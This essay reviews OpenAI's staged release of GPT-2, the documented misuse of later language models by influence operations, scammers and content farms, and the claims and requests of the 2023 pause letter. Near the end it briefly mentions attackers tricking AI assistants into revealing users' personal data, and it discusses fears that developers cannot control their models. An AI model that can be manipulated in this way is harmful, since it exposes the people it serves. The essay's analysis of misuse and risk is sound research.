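The full-size replica came out about six months after the February announcement, somewhat later than Lipton and Zelikman had expected. OpenAI's claim passed the test, since only one group is known to have published a comparable model in that time. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February, everyone would have had it immediately.

Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and several others that could have published large models chose not to. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and Grover's developers had explicitly adopted a staged approach like its own. So OpenAI gained time partly by persuading its peers, which worked only as long as every capable group agreed and could not have swayed a group that wanted to misuse the model in private.

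The length of the delay therefore depended on who wanted the model. A spammer without technical skills had to wait until August for the 774-million version or the Brown replica. Governments and large companies could train their own models. Howard had pointed this out about governments in February, and Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Clark later suspected that the secrecy itself encouraged people to make copies. If he was right, the gain was smaller for everyone, but nobody can say how soon the copies would have come without the secrecy.

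Six months compares well with the staged release of a later model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked after 12 days. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, gave this example in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She noted that staged releases have no standard timetable, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

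*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes OpenAI's aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI probed GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and published a summary of the model's limitations, but admitted that the probes were not comprehensive. On misuse, researchers learned a good deal about detection but found no reliable method. Nobody measured whether society had adapted.

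Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay had been counterproductive. He thought it held back research on countermeasures more than it held back replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognizing their own output. OpenAI had anticipated part of this objection in May, when it published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting so that researchers could train detectors without the full model. But they could not fine-tune it and study the altered output, which was the hardest to detect. OpenAI conceded some of Cohen's point when it gave easier detection as a reason for the final release.

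In the same article, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for future projects. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that had held back Grover, approved of the gradual approach but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare".

By November, the only reason left to withhold the full model was to set a precedent. The Brown replica had been public for more than two months, and others had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Withholding the full model during those last weeks can hardly have prevented any misuse, so that period provides no evidence of whether withholding works as a protection.

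### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could show

In its November post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had not seen malicious code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's staff had divided possible abusers into people with few skills and little money, people able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They looked for misuse mainly by watching public forums. The people they found discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their discussion had declined by May. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* attributes the early interest to the press coverage in February. It also acknowledges that state groups are harder to monitor and that several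 governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

This method is good at finding amateurs who boast or ask for help. It would probably miss a marketing firm that secretly used GPT-2 to write fake reviews, and almost certainly miss an intelligence service. Reading the text would not have helped much either, because detectors performed poorly on fine-tuned models. The problem persisted with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that defenders look for fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to work out who or what had written a text.

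A search that finds no misuse is more reassuring if it was likely to detect misuse. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that people seriously misused GPT-2. If OpenAI's monitoring had an 80% chance of noticing, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 17%. If it had a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The true chance is unknown and surely differed among the three groups, so the result is decent evidence about careless amateurs but very little about states.

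The time was also short. By November, the 124-million-parameter version had been public for nine months, the 355-million version for six and the 774-million version for less than three. OpenAI had not yet released the full model, which had worried it most. Clark's earliest date for mature, usable propaganda tools was one year after the announcement, which was still three months away. A campaign that someone began planning in August might not have reached the public by November.

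Journalists' summaries left out most of these limits. A week later the security company Sophos told readers that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write extremist propaganda and added, "That hasn't yet come to pass, OpenAI has found", although OpenAI had said only that it hadn't seen this happen.

### The replicas as a control group

As with the year-2000 repairs, the lack of evident abuse could mean that the precaution had worked or that there had been nothing to prevent. The Brown replica partly helps distinguish these explanations, because from late August anybody could download a full-size model even though OpenAI had not released its own. If withholding the model had been preventing widespread abuse, some should have appeared that autumn, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence of any.

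The replica has serious faults as a control group. It was public for only about ten weeks before OpenAI's November post, and OpenAI looked for its misuse, if at all, with the same limited methods. OpenAI had also released the 774-million-parameter version a few days before the replica appeared, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If a spammer ignored the replica in favor of OpenAI's well-known version, that choice would not be evidence about the danger of the larger size.

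OpenAI's warning also influenced the groups that copied GPT-2. Hugging Face and Grover's developers limited their own releases partly because of the debate the warning had started. A proper control would have been a world in which nobody raised the alarm and everybody published immediately.

The replica is evidence against the impression, left by the February headlines, that publishing a GPT-2-sized model would cause immediate and obvious harm. It is much weaker evidence against OpenAI's stated concern about misuse that might be gradual and hard to see.

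### What the year settled

| OpenAI's statement in 2019 | Position by November | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 | Confirmed | More than five groups said they had, and one published a full-size copy |
| Withholding limits who publishes first and gives the field time | Confirmed for about six months | Copying was easier than the delay suggests, and several groups held back by choice |
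| GPT-2's text can feel close to human quality | Confirmed with a person selecting samples | In one Cornell group, 72% found it credible, against 83% for real articles |
| People could use such models for misleading news and other abuse | Confirmed as a possibility for news and propaganda | Cornell and Middlebury produced both, though OpenAI found no strong evidence of real cases |
| The 355-million version carries much less risk than the full model | Weakened | Others could soon get the full size anyway, and readers' scores differed by less than a point |
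| Such technology makes disinformation cheaper | Untested | None of the partner studies reported how much money or labor GPT-2 saved |
| The public will need to become more skeptical of online text | Untested | Readers were often fooled, but nobody measured whether more skepticism would help |

In August, OpenAI also repeated its February remark about growing safety concerns without the hedge, writing that the problems of large models "are going to grow, rather than diminish". This is a real forecast, though it has no date or measure. It was about larger models, so GPT-2 could not test it.

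## Whether the misuses OpenAI listed have since appeared

In 2019, OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media content, and spam or phishing as possible misuses of GPT-2. By November 2019 it had no strong evidence of any of them, but people could run the model in private, which made misuse harder to detect. OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers in June 2020. Developers sent requests to OpenAI's computers instead of getting a copy of the model, so the company could monitor the requests and ban those who broke its rules.

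### What OpenAI saw from 2020 to 2022

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI's rules and detection tools had at first focused on the misuses it expected from research, such as misleading political content. It found a much wider range, including spam for dubious medical products and people using the model to act out racist fantasies. It had not foreseen some of these misuses and had underestimated how common others would be.

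Spam was on the 2019 list, and racist role-play is at least close to the list's "abusive" content. OpenAI misjudged which misuses would be most common. The list didn't rank them by frequency, so this error counts only against the way the company first organized its defenses.

OpenAI had also expected the danger to come from long texts, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It therefore limited how much text GPT-3 would produce at a time. A pilot study showed that the limits did little to reduce rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Zelikman had made a similar point in 2019 with his example of fake public comments. Zhang had judged GPT-2 by its news stories.

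OpenAI gave no total number of users and no estimate of how many abusers it had missed, so "hundreds" shows that people were misusing language models by 2022, but not how often.

### Misleading news articles

The clearest case of a propagandist adopting a language model is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using a model to rewrite the articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) dated the change from the suddenly original wording and from notes by the model that the operators forgot to delete. One note attributed the article to GPT-3, and another described the text as favoring Republicans and showing Democrats in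 a negative light.

Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day as they had in the more active part of the earlier period. They also covered a wider range of subjects, because they could now take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet and add the slant they wanted. In a survey experiment, the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

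If the number of staff stayed the same, each article took about 58% less labor. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people it employed or what it spent, and something else may have changed in the same month. The case is still better evidence than anything from 2019 for OpenAI's claim that such technology makes disinformation cheaper.

The effect on the public is harder to attribute to the model. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to support such stories by making the site look like a working newspaper. In 2019 TechTalks had argued that liars lacked a trusted source, not text, but the DC Weekly case suggests that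 easily produced text can help build a site that passes for a trusted source.

An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to refine articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors at real news outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented journalists.

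Far more misleading news comes from people who want advertising revenue. By March, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", which it defines as sites that publish a substantial amount of machine-written text without disclosing it and look as if people wrote them. One falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The page carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other well-known companies. NewsGuard linked only 358 of the sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

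In April 2023 NewsGuard had found 49 such sites, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The sixty-fold increase probably overstates the growth. In 2023 the analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often leave behind, while in 2026 they used a commercial detector and checked its results by hand. NewsGuard also sells its list to advertisers, so it has a reason to present the problem as large.

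Some newspapers now publish machine-written errors, though not necessarily to deceive. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector classified 9% of about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as wholly or partly machine-written. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the articles that the detector labeled fully machine-written, 41% contained claims that the model appeared to have made up. Such claims may mislead readers whatever the publisher intended, but unintended errors fall outside OpenAI's list of malicious uses, and the study drew no conclusions about intent.

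*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of pages on the web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the most prominent sites and 27.5% on the least prominent, as measured by links from other sites. These figures count a small business's chatbot-edited home page the same as a page of AI-generated propaganda, so they don't show how common misuse is.

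The same estimates put the share near zero before 2022, but they could have missed a modest amount of GPT-2 text because Visokay and colleagues calibrated their detectors on early pages by assuming that few of them were machine-written. That assumption cannot explain the much larger increase since 2023.

### Impersonation

By 2026, impersonation aided by a language model had real victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very probably in Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers, including real ones, and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover the money for upfront fees. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, but also to write advertisements and make a fake New York bar membership card.

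The scammers' own messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these losses. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms independently confirm that the scheme existed.

People have long posed as lawyers and officials, and some operations still do it without AI. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake research institute in Israel. It sampled 36 of the institute's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from real academics, publishing some under names such as Noam Chomsky's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that advertised the site, and removed wording that might mark the operators as Russian speakers. In both cases the model mainly contributed fluent language,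 which foreign impostors used to struggle to produce.

### Abusive or fake social media content

Fake posts are the most common misuse in OpenAI's reports on influence operations. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases, including one of comment spamming, apparently from the Philippines. The largest effort so far came to light when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These progress reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which posted in bulk, harassed dissidents and filed false complaints to get critics' accounts closed. The staff also ran models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

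Most of the posts OpenAI has traced reached few people. In the Iranian campaign, ChatGPT also wrote comments on the war in English and Persian. These typically got single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many from the operation's own accounts. In a campaign linked to the Russian network Rybar, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought an account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI.

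OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity that stays on a single platform, to six.

| Operation, with the month of OpenAI's report | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against American tariffs, June 2026 | Social media content | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a fake Israeli institute, August 2026 | Posts and replies that advertised the site | Low 3 |
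| Iranian articles in real news outlets, October 2026 | Refining articles and writing to editors | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America, October 2026 | Mostly reports to the operators' superiors | 5 |

The operation that spread furthest relied least on machine-written propaganda, and fakes made with AI were a minority of its work. Its operators set up a fake research center whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After Polish media covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning admirers of Bandera from entering Poland, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians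 using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Four cases are too few to generalize from, and OpenAI relies partly on operators' own reports, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Still, the cases fit TechTalks' 2019 prediction that people running fake accounts would have to find an audience themselves, because a text generator does not supply one.

### Spam and phishing

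Scammers use language models for ordinary office work as well as for messages to victims. In another Cambodian scheme, a group posed as a dating agency to attract young Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements and an automated chatbot, posing as a flirtatious receptionist, to direct the men to Telegram. Staff there used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". They also used it to do their bookkeeping and to estimate how much money they could extract from each man. Some asked it for tax advice and described themselves as scammers.

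This is close to what OpenAI meant by automating such content. Its investigators thought the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though they based this estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. The scammers found victims through paid advertisements aimed at men interested in golf and yachts, so, as with the fake posts, the machine-written text needed a way to reach people.

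The evidence is weaker for phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password or other access. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing. In February 2026, it described accounts, probably from China, that had drafted emails to American state officials and others in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The emails resembled attempts to win a target's trust before asking for something.

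These reports show who tried to misuse the models and what they asked for, but not how many people the messages fooled, because OpenAI sees what the scammer writes and rarely how the victim responds. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to send machine-written phishing emails to one group and emails by skilled humans to a comparable group, then count the replies. A fall in the number of badly written scams would not show that the model had made scams more effective, because the badly written ones may have fooled few people.

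### Clark's review of the list

Jack Clark, who had helped to make the 2019 decision, concluded in *Import AI 375* in June 2024 that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The misuse that OpenAI had thought imminent and significant was further away and, in his view, less significant so far. He wrote that the internet "still has integrity". He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content that people published to make money, which OpenAI had not listed because producing it requires no malicious intent.

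He said they got the timing wrong because he and his colleagues had imagined the wrong kind of abuser. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but very few groups, even in intelligence agencies, have a leading laboratory's skills and money. Misuse became common once products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. Later cases support his explanation, because scammers who ask a chatbot for tax advice and propagandists who forget to delete its notes from their work are not technically sophisticated. The credibility ratings that Cornell's readers gave in 2019 could not show whether an ordinary criminal could get the model to work.

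Clark complained that there were too few experiments, but he made an exception for the study comparing synthetic and real news articles, which had grounded the discussion in fact. Withholding GPT-2 may have led to more copies, as he suspected, but that isn't a strong argument against withholding it. If OpenAI had published the model, every potential abuser would have had the original, and the number of copies would hardly have mattered.

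Clark's argument about cost is stronger. To be cautious, he doubled both the $50,000 estimate for training GPT-2 and his own 2024 estimate of $250, which gives a 200-fold fall in five years. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the 2024 figure at about $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast.

He concluded that people who understand a technology can foresee what others will do with it, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He became warier of policies that rest on one imagined future. He still supported the 2019 request that governments monitor AI's effects and capabilities, because he thought such monitoring would be useful in any future.

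### Scoring the list

| | What the list committed OpenAI to | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | People could use language models for each of the four misuses | Real cases of all four | Correct, but an easy test |
| Timing | Nothing | Hundreds of abusers by 2022, and most detailed cases from 2023 on | None possible |
| Scale | Nothing beyond the idea of automation | Machine-written text on about a quarter of web pages, but no count of malicious text | None possible |
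| Severity | Nothing | Little reach for most fake posts, unverified losses from fraud | None possible, but less than Clark had expected |

OpenAI said that these kinds of misuse could happen, so a single case of each, whenever it came, would make the claim true. All four have occurred. OpenAI deserves only modest credit, though, because the entries were broad and fraud and propaganda are very old. Few of its critics had denied that someone would eventually use a language model for spam, and Howard had said he was sure of malicious use. OpenAI had acknowledged that the list might be incomplete, and it did omit junk published for advertising revenue and the translation and bookkeeping that scammers now seem to value.

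Timing can't be scored because OpenAI's list gave no dates. When Clark says the harm came late, he is comparing it with what he and his colleagues privately expected.

Clark's 2019 remark to MIT Technology Review, that people could use the technology for disinformation after "one or two years", can be checked. GPT-3 reached outside developers 16 months after the GPT-2 announcement. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles by GPT-3 and by real foreign propagandists, and measured how far the readers agreed with the propagandists' claims. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and when a person improved the instructions or picked out the best results, they were in some conditions as persuasive as the propagandists' articles. Clark was therefore about right on when the technology would be good enough for propaganda. But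 DC Weekly did not switch to using AI until September 2023, more than four and a half years after the announcement, so his regret in 2024 applies better to when people would use it. Others may have used it earlier without anybody noticing.

The best count of malicious use comes from OpenAI, which says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That is a minimum, since it leaves out anyone the company missed and anyone who used another developer's model. It can't be compared with the 2022 figure to show a trend, because that figure counted actors rather than networks.

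Clark's judgment that the harm had been limited dates from June 2024, and much has changed since then. The share of web pages with machine-written text has been growing nearly twice as fast as before 2025, and the Russian campaign in Latin America was the first that OpenAI rated at five. But generated text contributed little to that campaign, and no operation in the table reached a wide audience because of AI-written posts. Clark's judgment still looks right for influence operations. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds for fraud, because the main source is what scammers told a chatbot. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* reports that OpenAI's election monitors were also watching for fake images and cyberattacks by November 2026. OpenAI had not yet disclosed any operation directed at that month's American elections.

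### Whether later misuse justifies withholding GPT-2

Misuse of later models supports OpenAI's broader claims about the technology, including its forecast that safety concerns "may grow over time". It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, because doing so could prevent only the harm that people would have done with that model.

None of the cases in this section involved GPT-2. Anybody could download the full version from November 2019, but DC Weekly's operators were still copying other sites' articles almost four years later. They had a use for a program that rewrote news with a chosen slant, and they adopted one soon after chatbots became widely available. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak or awkward to be worth their trouble. This is evidence that releasing the full version in February 2019 would have done little harm, at least through propaganda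 of this kind.

The calculation behind an action threshold leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that misuse of all language models up to 2026 caused 1,000 units of harm, and that without the delay, people would have caused one of those units with GPT-2 in the six months before the Brown students published their copy. The delay could then have prevented at most one unit of harm, and was worthwhile only if its own downsides amounted to less than that. The other 999 units matter only if withholding GPT-2 changed how developers or the public handled later models.

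Withholding GPT-2 may have had a small effect on later misuse. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and began with a small group of users, which later allowed it to find and ban abusers. But a company that sells access has commercial reasons to do the same, so the 2019 decision may not have been the cause. Detection has also improved. In an independent test, the detector used in the newspaper study wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human texts, within the 0.1% error rate that OpenAI said in 2019 might be good enough. Other detectors remain weak. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. There is no evidence that the improvement came from the six months OpenAI gained.

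Neither these results nor the scams of 2026 were known in February 2019, so they can't show whether OpenAI was foolish to worry or wise to withhold GPT-2. The scams do show that a single developer has little control once others have comparable models. ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later progress reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

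## What the March 2023 pause letter asserted and what it asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked other organizations to hold back their models, whereas OpenAI had held back its own in 2019. The Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the text became public about a week later.

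The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organizations concerned with AI, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the Institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of professors. By 5 May the Institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

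### Claims, questions and requests

The letter is less than two pages long, and most of its sentences are requests, questions or claims about the state of AI at the time.

| Statement | Type | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity | Statement of possibility | Only proof that they cannot |
| Extensive research has shown these risks, and leading laboratories acknowledge them | Embedded claim | Cited works that do not show them, or laboratories that deny them |
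| Nobody is planning for advanced AI with the care it calls for | Embedded claim | Adequate plans, though the letter contains no standard of adequacy |
| Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build and release ever more powerful systems | Embedded claim | Laboratories that hold back while rivals go ahead, or that agree on limits |
| Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control these systems | Embedded claim | A developer who accurately forecasts what a new model will do, or who can reliably keep it within its rules |
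| AI systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks | Embedded claim | Poor results against people across a wide range of ordinary work |
| Should we let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilization? | Questions | Nothing |
| Developers should build powerful AI only when they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable | Principle | Nothing |
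| Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if they don't | Request | Nothing |
| Laboratories and outside experts should use the pause to write shared safety rules | Request | Nothing |
| AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption, especially to democracy | Forecast | Almost nothing, because the disruption could always come later |
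| Society has paused other dangerous technologies and can pause this one | Embedded claim about history, plus a claim that a pause is feasible | For the history, evidence that the earlier pauses never happened. For feasibility, the failure of a serious attempt |

None of these statements includes a date. The only time period in the letter is six months, the minimum length of the proposed pause.

The forecast is easy to miss because it sits in a list of requests. The Institute wanted governments to build institutions for coping with the disruptions "that AI will cause". It gave no date, size or measure for these disruptions, so nobody could check the forecast six months later or today.

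The four questions are more memorable. They show that the Institute thought the outcomes they describe were possible, but they give no probabilities or dates. The question about machines replacing people includes the word "eventually", so the fact that most people still had jobs in September 2023 does not refute what the Institute wrote.

The factual claims concerned the spring of 2023, so people could start checking them immediately, though some would have been hard to settle. The Institute cited two papers on GPT-4, one of them OpenAI's own technical report, to support the claim about general tasks, but it didn't say how many tasks, or which ones, a system had to do as well as a person. The claim that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the systems combines three claims. A single good counterexample would refute any one of them, but people could disagree about what counted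 as a counterexample. For example, OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained GPT-4 and could predict fairly well how often it would answer certain kinds of question correctly, but they could not explain why it gave a particular answer.

The Institute also based part of its case on a statement by OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to train them grew. The Institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." On paper, then, they disagreed about timing. OpenAI had not said how to recognize the right moment, and the Institute offered no test to show that it had come.

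### What the six months were for

The Institute said in its FAQ, published on 31 March, that it mainly hoped the competing companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely. It had also asked for new regulators, audits, liability rules and other government measures, which it acknowledged would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It thought a pause would help build the political will for them.

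The FAQ also states the assumption behind the Institute's urgency, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could compete with the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". The Institute added that it might be wrong. This assumption is not much easier to test than the letter's questions, because it gives no year or probability.

The letter also did not make clear when a pause would end. It asked for at least six months, but the Future of Life Institute's policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April, described the request as a pause "until" laboratories had rules ensuring that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's footnote on this standard claims ample legal precedent, but its example, a set of OECD principles, requires only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk",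 which is a much looser standard. Most people would say that a modern car poses no unreasonable risk, but nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that it will not kill anyone. A laboratory that wanted to comply could not have known what evidence would allow it to start training again, or who would judge that evidence.

It would also have had trouble knowing which systems the request covered. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted on 29 March that the letter defined neither a model's "power" nor how anybody would verify the pause. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, made the same complaint about "more powerful than GPT4" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested setting a threshold on the total computation in a training run,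 as a proxy for power, but named no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used for GPT-4, so the policy paper relied on an outside estimate of about eight times as much as the next largest model. To verify a pause, governments would have needed to monitor data centers and large purchases of chips, and the Institute was only then asking them to start.

The policy paper made seven recommendations:

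- Outside auditors should test and certify general-purpose AI systems, and others that could seriously affect people, before release.
- Governments should allow access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment.
- Each country should set up an agency with the power to investigate AI systems and enforce rules.
- Developers of general-purpose systems should be strictly liable for harm, which means that they would have to pay even if they had not been careless.
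- Developers should put hidden marks in their models, so that they could trace and act against leaks like that of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023.
- Governments should fund more research on making AI safe, and reserve for it at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory.
- Governments should support methods of tracing machine-made content and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

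The Future of Life Institute recommended these measures whether or not the laboratories paused. It conceded that six months might not be enough to carry them all out, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers worked. The Institute worried that laboratories could build a new model faster than governments could write a law, and its case did not depend on a disaster happening by September 2023.

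The policy paper is more alarming than the letter in places. The Institute wrote that, without safeguards, the risks of the new systems were "likely to result in substantial harm" in both the near and the longer term. It also expected the speed of development to make misinformation and discrimination significantly worse. These are forecasts, but they have no dates or measures, and the people who signed the letter three weeks earlier had not signed them.

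The paper also contains the nearest thing to a probability in any of the three documents. In a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would in the long run be extremely bad for humanity, on the level of extinction. Whether that figure justifies a pause depends on how much a pause would lower the risk. If it would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times as bad as the harm done by the pause. Many people would accept that human extinction meets this test. But if the risk would stay at 10%, the pause is not justified, however bad the catastrophe would be. Someone could therefore accept the experts' figure and still reject the letter because they think six months would change nothing.

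### What the signatories meant

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Their sample is small, and signatories who wanted to air their views may have been more likely to reply. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and it puts the number of signatures at over 50,000, nearly twice the Institute's own count in early May. But the interviewees read and approved the accounts of their views, so the paper is a good source for what they thought.

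Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter raise. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but he signed because the prominent names gave it a chance of some public impact.

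All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and they hoped the letter would make developers, regulators or the public pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many worried mainly about problems they could already see, such as job losses, phishing and false information. They also shared the concern in the letter that nobody understood the systems. Struckman and Kupiec quote an exchange between Russell and Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of one of the two GPT-4 papers the letter cites. Russell asked whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

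One signatory, the software researcher James Koppel, was mainly worried about human extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. This threshold for action is much stricter than the letter's rule, because it would rule out building such systems for as long as the risk stayed above 1%.

Three better-known signatories also described the pause as a way to gain time, but none of them said when harm would come. Bengio told a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Russell said in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that governments move slowly and the pause would let regulation catch up. Peter Stone, a computer scientist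 at the University of Texas, wanted some experience of how people use and misuse current models before anyone raced to build the next ones.

These statements make it hard to claim that thousands of experts predicted a catastrophe in 2023. They also weaken the letter's authority. Vardi signed despite rejecting almost every line, so his signature is no evidence for any particular line, and the same may be true of thousands of others. The 27,565 signatures show widespread unease about the speed of AI development, but they are not separate assessments of whether laboratories could control their systems.

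### Whether the letter exaggerated what AI could do

Some of the letter's harshest critics in the spring of 2023 were researchers who agreed that AI was doing harm. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the letter described a speculative version of each problem and ignored the version already hurting people.

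On propaganda, they argued, much as TechTalks had in 2019, that the hard part is distributing it. They were more worried about people trusting a chatbot that makes mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they thought the immediate problem was companies using artists' work without payment and paying workers less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text. On loss of control, they pointed to security flaws in existing products that could let attackers trick an AI assistant into revealing its user's personal data.

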